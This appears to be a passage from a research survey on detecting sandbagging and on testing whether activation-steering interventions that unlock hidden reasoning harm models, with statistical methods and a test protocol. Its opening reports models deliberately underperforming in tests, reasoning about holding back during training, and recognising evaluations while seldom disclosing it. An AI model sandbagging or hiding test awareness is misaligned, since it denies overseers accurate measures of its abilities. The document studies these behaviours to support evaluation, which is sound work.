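Some commercial models have sandbagged in tests that gave them an incentive to. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1, all from 2024, underperformed without being instructed to. Tice and colleagues later used the developer's note from that experiment with Mistral Large. More recently, Jang and colleagues found that frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training when they have enough information about the training. Although the models could make such plans, they were less inclined to act on them.

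The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after release, searched the records of its past test runs. It reported in *White Box Control at UK AISI* that it found no evidence of sandbagging across a wide range of models and tasks. It did find some cases in which a model recognised that it was being tested, and some soft refusals, in which a model avoids a task without openly declining it. A soft refusal lowers a score just as sandbagging does, so a tester has to read the answers to tell the two apart. The search looked for overt signs, so it could have missed a model that gave plausible wrong answers without comment.

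The figures from 2026 system cards, which are developers' reports on testing new models, mostly concern whether models recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI results in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. More broadly, AISI's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

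To sandbag only when it matters, a model needs some ability to recognise a test, but it may also recognise a test and do its best. If newer models recognise tests more often and mention it less, finding no overt signs in their transcripts is weaker evidence of honest effort than it was for the models in AISI's earlier search.

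## Testing whether an intervention harms models that already reason

An auditor who cannot tell whether a model is sandbagging will sometimes try to unlock one that isn't. A developer who steers a model to reason more will also steer it on questions it could already solve. Both need to know how the intervention affects a model that already shows the ability.

An intervention is non-destructive if, on such a model, it causes no loss larger than a margin fixed in advance. To test this, an experimenter runs one model on the same questions with and without the intervention, keeping the prompt, sampling rule, length limit and scoring the same. Let A₀ be the accuracy the model would have over an unlimited supply of such questions without the intervention, A₁ its accuracy with the intervention, and m the margin. The claim is then

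A₁ − A₀ > −m

The largest acceptable loss, or margin, depends on the purpose of the intervention. An auditor looking for one clear sign of a hidden ability can tolerate a large loss, while a developer who plans to steer every answer might not accept a loss of even one point. The experimenter has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that the results satisfy.

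The experimenter also has to fix the intervention's settings beforehand and show that the same settings unlock a locked model. Without the second requirement, UNLOCK could pass the test at a strength of zero, where it has no effect.

### Why gap recovered does not measure harm

In a model that already reasons, the gap between the locked and reference scores can be tiny or negative, which makes gap recovered useless as a measure of harm. Qwen2.5-7B scores 90.3% on SVAMP under the direct prompt but only 85.0% under the CoT prompt that serves as the reference. UNLOCK lowers the direct score to 89.3%, and the formula gives

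(89.3 − 90.3) / (85.0 − 90.3) = −1.0 / −5.3 = 19%

A loss therefore looks like a partial recovery. The gap on GSM8K is only 1.8 points, so a loss of that size would count as −100%. The plain difference between the two scores avoids both problems.

### UNLOCK's scores under a direct prompt

Balasubramanian and colleagues applied UNLOCK to three base models that already did well under the direct prompt. Each direction came from another model in the same family.

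| Base model and benchmark | Direct prompt (%) | With UNLOCK (%) | Change (points) | CoT prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 85.2 | 85.3 | +0.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 46.1 | 46.5 | +0.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SVAMP | 90.3 | 89.3 | −1.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 89.6 | 89.7 | +0.1 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 51.8 | 52.2 | +0.4 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 89.7 | 90.7 | +1.0 | 83.0 |
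| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 85.3 | 92.4 | +7.1 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 50.5 | 52.3 | +1.8 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 93.3 | 93.0 | −0.3 | 86.7 |

Seven of the nine scores rose, and the largest loss was one point. Qwen3-8B answered about 94 more GSM8K questions correctly, so the direct prompt had evidently not brought out its full ability.

The CoT prompt harmed these models more than UNLOCK did. It lowered five of the nine scores, four of them by between 4.7 and 6.7 points. Part of that loss may come from the 512-token limit, which penalises any prompt that makes answers longer. Still, this difference is the best argument for using UNLOCK instead of a CoT prompt when nobody knows whether a model needs help.

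Balasubramanian and colleagues use a different comparison to argue that steering is non-destructive. They say that the steered Qwen2.5 models perform within 2% of their post-trained versions, which received the CoT prompt. This does not show that steering did no harm, because a post-trained version is a different model under a different prompt. For example, the post-trained Qwen3-8B scores 81.6% on GSM8K, so steering could have lowered the base model from 85.3% to 80% and still left it within two points of the post-trained score.

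The individual scores also differ by more than 2%. Steered Qwen2.5-7B scores 5.1 points below its post-trained version on GSM8K and 2.4 points below it on SVAMP. Steered Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 5.3 points below its post-trained version on GSM8K and 4.5 points above it on MATH.

### How many questions the test needs

The before-and-after comparison in the table is the right one, but with a few hundred questions, a one-point change could be chance, and so could the absence of a loss. An ordinary significance test does not help, because it checks whether the data rule out "no difference". A small enough experiment will almost never rule that out, so "no significant loss" is easy to get.

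A non-inferiority test requires evidence that an intervention does little or no harm, rather than evidence that it does harm. Medical researchers use it to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an established one. The intervention passes only if the data rule out a loss as large as a preset margin, so it usually fails in a small experiment.

Because the model answers each question twice, the experimenter can compare the answers in pairs. Questions that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, contribute nothing to the difference. What matters is the number of broken answers, b, which were right before the intervention and wrong after it, and the number of fixed answers, f, which went from wrong to right. With n questions,

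change = (f − b) / n

standard error = √(b + f − (f − b)²/n) / n

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the change. The intervention passes if the whole interval lies above −m.

The published SVAMP scores are all consistent with a test of 300 questions, so Qwen2.5-7B went from 271 correct answers to 268. Balasubramanian and colleagues report only totals, not how many answers steering broke or fixed. If, hypothetically, it broke 13 and fixed 10, the change would be −3/300, or −1.0 points, with a standard error of √(23 − 0.03)/300, or 1.6 points. The 95% interval would run from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 2.1, so the result could not rule out a loss of two points.

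The SVAMP test showed a loss of one point on 300 questions, which cannot rule out a true loss of two points, whatever the counts of broken and fixed answers. In the most favourable case, steering broke three answers and fixed none. The formula is unreliable for such small counts, but an exact calculation puts the upper limit on the share of broken answers at about 2.9%, which is above the two-point margin.

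If steering broke and fixed answers on GSM8K's 1,319 questions at the same rates as in the smaller test, it would break about 57 and fix about 44. The interval for the change in accuracy would be −1.0 ± 1.5 percentage points. Its lower end is −2.5, so even the larger test would narrowly fail.

The real GSM8K result for Qwen2.5-7B was better, with one more correct answer than before. Whether it passes depends on how many answers changed:

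| Invented counts for GSM8K | Change and 95% interval (points) | Rules out a 2-point loss? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 broken, 51 fixed | +0.1 ± 1.5 | Yes |
| 165 broken, 166 fixed | +0.1 ± 2.7 | No |

The second row is roughly what one would expect if the answers before and after steering were unrelated. That is unlikely when the same model is steered only weakly, and the result passes as long as fewer than about 195 answers changed. The per-question answers would show how many did.

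The same arithmetic gives the size of test to plan for. If the intervention really has no effect on average and changes a share r of the answers, the test has an 80% chance of passing when

n ≈ 7.85 r / m²

If 7.7% of answers change, as in the SVAMP example, a test needs about 1,500 questions for a margin of two points and about 6,000 for a margin of one point.

### Equal averages can hide changed answers

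The two rows for GSM8K have the same average but describe very different interventions. Of the 1,124 answers that were correct before steering, 50 (4%) become wrong in the first row and 165 (15%) in the second. The model could lose most of its usefulness to someone who relies on it for one kind of problem, even if the overall score stays the same. Evaluations should therefore report the percentage of correct answers that become wrong alongside the average.

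If the model samples its tokens at random, its answers to some questions will differ between two runs even without the intervention. The experimenter then needs a second run without the intervention to measure how many answers change by chance.

The answers that an intervention fixes may also differ in kind from those it breaks. Balasubramanian and colleagues show Qwen2.5-7B multiplying a matrix by a vector with and without steering. It correctly got 11 and 44 both times, but the scoring program rejected the unsteered answer, which was written as a list, and accepted the steered one, which was written as a column. If steering fixed the format of twenty answers and broke the reasoning in twenty others, the score would stay the same even though the model was reasoning worse. Balasubramanian and colleagues say such formatting differences are rare in models above seven billion parameters, but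 Qwen2.5-7B is one of the models they use to show that UNLOCK does no harm.

### Settings tuned to each model

Balasubramanian and colleagues searched for the settings with the best accuracy. Such a search selects settings that unlock a locked model, but for a model that already reasons, it selects settings that do little damage, such as a low strength. Their list of best settings omits the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models in the table above.

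The results therefore show that harmless settings exist for these three models and that a search can find them. An auditor without reliable answers to guide the search would have to reuse settings that unlocked another model, and the experiments do not show how much harm those settings would do.

The mathematics experiments come closer to a test with fixed settings. Their targets were base models given a CoT prompt, and most of these models already solved many of the problems. In the task-agnostic version, Balasubramanian and colleagues chose one group of settings using other problems and applied it to all four benchmarks. With directions from general post-trained models, 3 of 48 scores were lower than without steering, and the largest drop was 2.8 points, for Qwen3-4B on AGIEval Math.

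The task-conditioned version, tuned separately for each benchmark, did worse. Seven of 48 scores fell, four of them by more than two points. Qwen3-8B fell from 77.1% to 73.8% on the Deepmind Math benchmark, and Qwen3-14B fell from 34.7% to 31.5% on Minerva Math. This is probably because the tuning used only 32 questions per benchmark. Each answer was worth 3.1 points, so the search could not reliably reject harmful settings.

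These losses do not prove harm either. Nearly all the Minerva scores in the paper are consistent with a test of 222 questions, so Qwen3-14B's drop would be seven questions. If steering made 15 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right, the change would be −3.2 ± 4.2 points, an interval that includes zero. Among 96 comparisons, some scores should fall by chance. The same model also gained 4.5 points on Minerva Math with the task-agnostic direction. But results this uncertain also cannot show that UNLOCK is harmless to within two points.

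Balasubramanian and colleagues report CoT transfer only with the direct prompt. A natural further test would be to add the CoT direction on top of a CoT prompt, to see how it affects a model such as Qwen1.5-14B that already reasons well with that prompt.

### Honest-condition controls for locked models

Researchers who lock models on purpose have a better unlocked condition for comparison, because the same weights show the full ability when the prompt contains the password or asks for honest answers. Le and colleagues run two controls for each grafting result. A random direction must fail to unlock the model, and the graft being tested must not harm the honest model.

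Grafting should disturb an unlocked model less than adding a vector does. In the locked Qwen2.5-1.5B described earlier, the average coordinate along the direction was −28 without the password and +68 with it. Grafting sets the coordinate to 68 in both cases, so it moves the locked model by 96 on average and barely moves the unlocked one. Adding 96 would also bring the locked model to 68, but it would push the unlocked model to 164, far outside its normal range. Grafting does, however, erase any information that later layers used from the coordinate's variation between questions.

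For the multiple-choice locks, Le and colleagues report that grafting preserved accuracy with the password, but they give no figures for the change. Each run used 100 test questions, so even if a graft made none of 100 correct answers wrong, a loss of up to 3.6 points would remain possible.

Their results for writing code do include figures, which vary widely. The figures are the shares of programs that passed their tests when the prompt contained the password, with and without the graft.

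| Model | Gain when locked (points) | Loss when unlocked (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 25 | −1 (a gain) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 39 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 53 | 4 |
| StarCoder2-7B (one run) | 31 | 12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17 | 22 |

Each gain is the gap multiplied by the share of it that grafting recovered. In Qwen3-4B, grafting lowered the unlocked model's score by more than it raised the locked model's. Le and colleagues describe losses of up to four points as preserved fluency. With a margin of two points for acceptable loss, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B would have failed as well, which shows why testers have to set the margin before they see the results.

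Niyigaba and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that intervening does no harm. They switched off the selected attention heads in models prompted to answer correctly. Across four models and four ways of grouping the heads, the largest fall in MMLU accuracy was 1.25 points. The scores are consistent with a 400-question test, on which that fall would be five answers. A test of that size is too small to rule out a two-point loss.

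They then repeated the experiment in Mistral-24B on all 13,228 MMLU test questions, using three measures of how heads vary together. Accuracy fell by at most 0.25 points under the honest prompt and rose by 12 to 18 points under the prompt to answer badly. The sample is large enough to bound the loss under the honest prompt without per-question data. Even if every answer had changed, which is impossible with so small a loss in a model that is usually right, the confidence interval would extend only to −1.95 points.

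The selected heads were active under the honest prompt, with outputs 9 to 22% larger on average than those of random heads from the same layers in Mistral-24B and Qwen3-32B. But the intervention applied only to the last token of the prompt, and the model then had to produce a single letter. In a written solution, a disturbance would have many more opportunities to cause errors. The figures also do not apply to the trained version of the method, which recovers more by adjusting the heads instead of silencing them.

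Some simple interventions can do more harm than these. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was largely unaffected by the prompt to answer badly and still scored 48.75% on the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP. When Niyigaba and colleagues prefilled its response with a commitment to answer correctly, its score fell to 33.25%. Adding noise to its weights lowered the score to 42.35%. Prefill was among the best methods on the password-locked Mistral models, so a good result on a locked model is weak evidence of how a method will affect a partly unlocked one.

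The honest models that Tice and colleagues tested got steadily worse as the noise increased, and at the highest levels their output became incoherent. The ratios of 1.00 to 1.14 for these models don't reflect that damage, because they compare the best score at any noise level with the starting score. The noise levels include zero, so the ratio can never fall below 1.00. The damage doesn't matter for detecting sandbagging, since an auditor can throw the noisy copies away, but it makes noise a destructive way to restore an ability.

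### Steering models that already reason at length

The models in UNLOCK's tests wrote fairly short solutions. Models that already reason at length are a harder case, because pushing them to reason more may add reasoning they can't use. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) steered three such models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, in the opposite direction to reduce needless self-checking.

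Zhuang and colleagues began with paragraphs in which keywords such as "wait" suggested that the model was checking its work or changing its approach, and compared its activations there with those in paragraphs that continued the calculation. The keywords were a poor guide to the behaviour. When the researchers let the model continue ten times from just before each of 541 such paragraphs, the behaviour reappeared in at least eight continuations for only 36 of them. They computed a direction in activation space from those 36 paragraphs and subtracted it from the model's activations at paragraph breaks while it reasoned.

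| Model | MATH-500 before (%) | After (%) | Words before | Words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.8 | 78.4 | 1,547 | 1,008 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2 | 81.6 | 1,660 | 1,147 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6 | 81.2 | 1,323 | 1,016 |

They computed the direction in the first model and applied it unchanged to the other two. For those two models, this is close to the fixed-settings test that UNLOCK lacks, and the gains are far too large to be due to chance.

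The gains may come more from finishing within the token limit than from better reasoning. Zhuang and colleagues cut answers off at 4,096 tokens. When they lowered the limit to 1,024, the first model's unsteered score fell from 60.8% to 18.2%, so a model that often reaches the limit benefits from anything that shortens its answers. With a generous limit, the same intervention might remove necessary checks.

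When Zhuang and colleagues added the direction instead of subtracting it, accuracy fell from 18.2% to 12.6% at a strength of 20, to 7.0% at 50 and to 3.8% at 70. This test used a simpler version of the direction and the limit of 1,024 tokens.

UNLOCK also tends to lengthen answers, so it seems most likely to harm a model that reasons at length under a tight token limit. None of its targets was such a model. Other ways of encouraging more reasoning, such as inserting "wait", have hurt models that already showed their work.

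Harm can also depend on how hard the questions are. Vitenko's steering stayed within its preset two-point limit on ordinary MATH problems but exceeded it on competition problems. A model can lose some of its reasoning ability and still solve easy questions, so a test for harm should include problems near the limit of what the model can do. All three of UNLOCK's unlocked models score about 90% on SVAMP, so it is too easy to reveal much.

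### Harm that the benchmark does not measure

A model can keep its score and still become worse to use. The circuit-broken model from Hofstätter's group is an extreme case. After Le and colleagues grafted it, its answer letters were mostly right, but its free text scored only 0.45 for coherence, compared with about 1.0 for the ordinary password-locked models.

The available evidence suggests that UNLOCK's mathematics directions do not harm fluency. Balasubramanian and colleagues counted repeated passages in the wrong answers of the Qwen3 and Ministral models, and the steered models repeated themselves less. However, steered answers open in a narrower range of ways, which could disadvantage anyone who samples many solutions and keeps the best, because less varied attempts are more likely to fail together. A test with one answer per question cannot detect this problem, and the paper leaves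 the study of diversity to later work.

Researchers have mostly not tested whether these interventions worsen performance on unrelated tasks. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured the effect of a reasoning direction on reasoning benchmarks, and Zhuang and colleagues tested theirs only on MATH-500. A developer who left such a direction on would also apply it to translations, summaries and conversations.

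Safety behaviour is the most worrying gap. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2025), which Le and colleagues cite, argues that activation steering compromises the safety of language models. UNLOCK's experiments could hardly have revealed such a loss because they used base models, which developers have not yet trained to refuse harmful requests the way an assistant does.

UNLOCK's mathematics direction is the difference between a post-trained model and its base, so it may also contain other changes from post-training, including changes in how readily the model refuses. Other researchers have already transferred refusal directions between models. Steering an assistant with UNLOCK's direction could make it refuse too little or too much, and a mathematics score would not detect either problem.

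### A test protocol

A test of non-destructiveness could run as follows.

1. Choose a locked model and one that already shows the ability under the same kind of prompt. A password-locked model can serve as both, without and with its password. Include an ordinary unlocked model as well, because artificial locks may respond differently.

2. Find settings that unlock the locked model, using questions set aside for the purpose, and then freeze them. If the method requires new tuning for every model, freeze the tuning procedure instead, including its number of questions, and test the procedure as a whole on fresh questions.

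3. Write down the margin and the benchmarks before testing the unlocked model. Estimate from a small trial how many answers the intervention changes, and use that share to set the number of questions. For a margin of two points, expect to need well over a thousand.

4. Run the unlocked model with and without the intervention, with identical prompts and a token limit that rarely cuts off either version. Add a second run without the intervention if sampling is random. Add a run with a random direction of the same strength, to see whether any harm comes from the particular direction or from disturbing the model at all.

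5. Count the broken and fixed answers on each benchmark and compute the interval for the change. The intervention passes if the whole interval lies above the negative margin, and it has done unacceptable harm if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes the negative margin, the test is inconclusive and needs more questions. Require a pass on every benchmark, since a gain on one can hide a loss on another in the average.

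6. Read a sample of the broken and fixed answers. Separate errors of reasoning from changes in format or language and from answers that ran out of tokens.

7. Repeat the comparison on tasks unrelated to reasoning, on harmful requests that the model should refuse and on harmless ones that it should answer. Each needs its own margin, and for harmful requests the acceptable loss may be close to zero.

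8. Publish the result for every question, together with the gain that the same frozen settings produced in the locked model.

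## What a change in answer length shows

Researchers often point to longer answers to explain why an intervention corrects wrong ones, since counting the answers it breaks and fixes does not explain this. On the question about James's sprints, for instance, steering turned Qwen1.5-14B's one-line answer into several lines of working. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that UNLOCK lengthened the average output for every model-benchmark pair in their CoT comparison. They take this as support for the view that UNLOCK brings out reasoning and doesn't just change the surface of the output.

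Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A model that writes out its reasoning uses tokens to do so.
2. After the intervention, the model uses more tokens.
3. Therefore, after the intervention, the model reasons.

The first premise is true almost by definition, but it covers only written reasoning, and some models solve multi-step problems with hardly any text. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B logic puzzles about the order of three objects. Under a direct prompt, it solved 94.0% of them with an average of seven tokens per answer. The second premise is a measurement, which can go wrong in several ways. Even if both premises hold, the conclusion does not follow, because repetition and restating the question also make an answer longer.

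Longer answers can still be evidence of reasoning. Their weight depends on the ratio

P(longer answers | the model began to reason) / P(longer answers | it did not)

For a model that used to answer in about 40 characters, the numerator of this fraction is close to 1, since any written step adds text. A further check strengthens the evidence by ruling out other causes of the added length, which lowers the denominator. Balasubramanian and colleagues made three such checks.

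### UNLOCK's three measurements

In the CoT experiments, the researchers sorted outputs by length in characters and computed the share of correct answers at each length. They counted an output as long if it exceeded 50 characters, about the length of their answer template, so a long output had to contain something besides the answer. After steering, more outputs were long, and a higher proportion were correct. Accuracy would not have risen if the added text were only padding.

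However, the comparison does not hold the question fixed. Suppose a model writes steps only for easy questions, which it would get right anyway. Its long answers would be correct more often than its short ones, even though the steps contributed nothing. Comparing answers to the same question before and after steering avoids this problem. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The locked model correctly answered 72, and a weakly steered version wrote one line of arithmetic and gave the same answer. That output counts as longer and correct, but steering did not improve accuracy on this question.

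For the mathematics experiments, Balasubramanian and colleagues used a stricter measure, length-to-answer. It counts text only up to the final answer, because many models go on to repeat themselves or hallucinate, and it includes only correct outputs. Length-to-answer usually rose after steering, so the extra length did not come only from text after the answer or from long failed attempts.

A rise in average length-to-answer could come from a change in which questions the model solves. Suppose an unsteered model solves 60 easy questions in 300 tokens each. The steered model solves the same 60 at the same length, plus ten harder ones that take 800 tokens each. The average over solved questions rises from 300 to 371 tokens, even though the answers to the original 60 did not get longer. To test whether steering lengthens answers, an experimenter would need to compare only the questions that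 the model solves both with and without steering.

Minerva Math was the exception, since length-to-answer did not rise there, but accuracy still rose for some models. Qwen3-14B gained 4.5 points, and Ministral-3-8B went from 29.3% to 34.7% with a steering direction from the 3B model. These gains are only about ten and twelve questions, but they suggest that steering can help without making successful solutions longer.

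For the third measurement, Balasubramanian and colleagues counted how often substrings of various lengths recurred in wrong answers, and found a peak at 128 to 256 characters. That is roughly one to three sentences, so the failing models were probably repeating whole steps of their work. Unsteered models repeated themselves more than steered ones, so steering probably doesn't lengthen answers by causing loops. But steering also changes which answers are wrong, which weakens the comparison. A looping answer can also continue to the token limit, so a few loops may account for much of the count.

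No experiment includes all three checks. The length groups come from the CoT experiments, and the other two checks come from the mathematics experiments on Qwen3 and Ministral models. The paper's largest gains, on GSM8K, are therefore supported by only the weakest of the three.

The answers also differ in what their steps do, which these counts don't capture. One problem was to solve log₃ₓ 4 = log₂ₓ 8. The unsteered model wrote eleven numbered steps, but in the fifth it turned a product of logarithms into a sum, and it concluded that there was no solution. The steered model reached the correct answer, 4/27, in nine steps. Another problem was to find the row of Pascal's triangle whose entries average 51.2. The unsteered model tried rows 10, 11 and 12, moving further from the target each time, and never gave an answer. The steered model tried rows 6 to 9 and found that row 9 fits.

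### Turning on a few features

He, Xiong and colleagues tested more directly whether answer length and reasoning can vary independently. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. They looked for features that were more active under a CoT prompt than under a direct prompt. Then they gave the model a direct prompt and strengthened one to ten of these features, only while it produced the first token of its answer.

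The table shows GSM8K results, with average tokens per answer in brackets. The last two columns give the gap recovered in accuracy and in length, with the CoT prompt as the reference for both. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model | Direct prompt | With features | CoT prompt | Accuracy gap closed | Length gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.8% (66) | 74.8% (651) | 77.4% (694) | 94% | 93% |
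| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) | 89% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) | 85% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) | 71% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) | 94% | 127% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) | 96% | 28% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) | 102% | 89% |

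R1-Distill-Llama-8B fits the simple argument well, because its accuracy and answer length both rose nearly to their levels under the CoT prompt. The other models show that accuracy and length need not rise together. Llama-3.3-70B recovered 85% of the accuracy gap with 16% of the extra length. An experimenter who expected recovered reasoning to be as long as a CoT answer would have missed most of this effect. The steered answers were still several times longer than the direct ones, so the result does not show that the models reasoned without writing anything.

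Strengthening random features in Llama-3.1-8B brought accuracy to only 26.1%, with an answer length of 29 tokens. He, Xiong and colleagues also wrote a prompt for imitation reasoning, which asked the model to restate the problem with words such as "First" and "Therefore" but to calculate nothing. The chosen feature was even less active under this prompt than under the direct one, so it does not simply respond to the format of reasoning. Among answers written under the same prompt, the feature's activity was almost uncorrelated with whether the answer was correct.

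They then reversed the intervention by suppressing 25 of the features throughout the answer in Qwen3-4B under a CoT prompt. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, while the average length rose from 421 tokens to 479. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 62.8%, and length fell from 458 tokens to 401. The model still wrote long answers but reasoned much worse, so length alone is not enough to show that a model's reasoning works. The GSM8K figure may exaggerate the damage, because a limit near 512 tokens seems to have cut off some answers. The puzzles appear to have had a higher limit, which makes them better evidence.

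Suppressing 25 features at every step could also have damaged the model generally. He, Xiong and colleagues tried random features as a control for strengthening, but not for suppression.

### Length and correctness among answers with steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, its longer answers are often the wrong ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports this pattern for nearly all the models it examines. The pattern appears well below the token limit, so cut-off answers cannot be the only cause. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) groups the answers to each AIME problem by relative length and finds that accuracy rises with length and then falls in DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

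The pattern also holds among answers to a single question. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several answers by the same model, excluding those with an unfinished chain of thought. On mathematics benchmarks, choosing the answer with the shortest chain raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points over a random choice. Across all benchmarks, choosing the one with the longest chain lowered it by 5.4 to 18.8 points.

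A model that takes a wrong turn may write more as a result, so a link between longer answers and errors doesn't show that extra reasoning causes the errors. Wang and Reid (2026) tried to remove this effect in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* They sampled many answers from each of 25 models and paired short answers with ones at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. One language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden, and a second checked its decisions.

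Before pairing, length and accuracy in Qwen3-4B's think mode correlated at −0.25, but the correlation almost disappeared once the plan was the same. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answers to MATH-500 problems were 0.5 points less accurate, with an interval from −1.0 to 0. Longer answers helped DeepSeek's R1-Distill models by 1.9 points. They also helped some models without reasoning training, such as Mistral-7B, which gained 7.9 points on GSM8K.

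Wang and Reid also had a language model label the extra text without knowing which answer was correct. Restating and elaborating did not distinguish pairs in which the longer answer won from those in which it lost, but checking a result did, most clearly in the R1-Distill models. These findings are compatible with UNLOCK's because UNLOCK's CoT experiments move a model from writing no steps to writing some, while Wang and Reid compare two ways of writing the same steps. Together, the findings suggest that a model benefits mostly from starting to write steps and little from writing them at greater length.

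But more reasoning can also make answers worse. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes models that reach a correct solution, keep going and revise it into a wrong one. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) finds that accuracy rises with length until the model becomes unstable and repeats itself. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), researchers generated five answers per question and sorted them by length. Longer answers did better on two benchmarks and worse on two others. When the researchers added misleading material to the prompt, longer answers did worse on all four. An intervention that lengthens answers could therefore look helpful or harmful depending on the benchmark.

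### Filler tokens

Extra tokens might help even if they mean nothing, because each one gives the model another pass through its layers. If longer answers helped only for this reason, the content of the steps would not matter.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tests this by placing dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. Filler before the question had no such effect, as one would expect if the model uses the extra passes to work on a question it has already read. The prompts included five worked examples with filler, which may have shown the models how to use it.

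Wang and Reid found almost no benefit from filler when they padded concise written solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Solutions of similar length with fuller reasoning scored 2 to 25 points higher than the padded ones. The two results may be compatible because DeepSeek V3 had no written steps, so filler could replace some of the missing computation, while the models in the padding test were given written steps.

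Not all models can use filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which performance fell when dots replaced written reasoning, and later work in which models learned to use filler through training. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) links the benefit of meaningless text to shifts in the model's activations, which steering also changes.

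An experimenter could easily add a filler control to UNLOCK by giving the locked model a direct prompt followed by as many dots as the steered answer has tokens. If accuracy stayed low, the content of the steps would matter. If it rose to the steered level, the model would have recovered a real ability, but the written steps would be poor evidence of how it reached its answers. A second test would be to change a number in the steered model's working and let the model continue. A model that relies on its steps should usually reach a different answer.

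Measurements from inside the model could supplement answer length. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured the norm, or magnitude, of each activation vector. Norms were higher when models wrote out their thinking than when they answered directly, especially in later layers. The researchers also shrank the highest-norm activations in the last quarter of Qwen3-14B's layers to a tenth of their size. Accuracy fell much further than when they shrank the same share of activations chosen at random.

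This measure would suit UNLOCK, which restores each activation's norm after adding its direction and so does not raise the norm directly. But it would have to be averaged over tokens. Zhang, Ding and colleagues choose among several answers by adding up the norms of all tokens, so a longer answer can win without any sign of more intense reasoning. For example, 300 tokens with a norm of 8 each score higher than 200 tokens with a norm of 10 each.

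### How length measurements mislead

A token limit distorts both accuracy and length. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-4B averaged 510 tokens under He, Xiong and colleagues' CoT prompt, with a standard deviation of only 12, and scored 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A limit of 512 tokens therefore probably cut off most answers before the model chose an option. He, Xiong and colleagues attribute the poor result to the benchmark, which they think depends little on multi-step reasoning. But R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which evidently had a higher limit, averaged 3,573 tokens on the same questions and scored 42.9%, compared with 34.3% under the direct prompt.

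The limit probably affected Qwen3-4B's reference score on GSM8K too. The table gives 61.1%, but Balasubramanian and colleagues measured 91.1% for the same model with a different CoT prompt and no chat template. With 91.1% as the reference, the features close 45% of the accuracy gap, not 96%. Cut-off answers also make different lengths look equal, because every answer that would have passed the limit stops there. A study should therefore report the share of answers that reach the limit.

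Comparing answers by characters can give a different result from comparing them by tokens. At a high rank, UNLOCK made Qwen1.5-14B reason in Chinese about how much profit Mike keeps after buying a shirt. The steered model correctly answered $800, while the locked model had answered $1,600. The three steps in Chinese take about 80 characters, while a plain English translation takes about 170. Judged by characters, the Chinese answer would seem to contain about half as much reasoning. Tokens are a better measure of computation, but model families divide text into tokens differently, so token counts are also hard to compare between them.

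Text after the answer is a particular problem with base models, which may keep writing after they finish the task. Measuring length-to-answer excludes that text, but it can also exclude a genuine check the model makes after first stating the answer. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which answer counts if the model states more than one final answer.

A few very long outputs can also raise an average while most answers stay the same. On GPQA Diamond, strengthening the feature raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 2 tokens to 43, while accuracy went from 28.7% to 28.2%. The standard deviation was 103, more than twice the average. If one answer in seven ran to about 295 tokens and the rest stayed at two, the average and standard deviation would be almost exactly the same as these. The median, or the share of answers that became longer, would show whether most answers had changed.

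### Reading length and accuracy together

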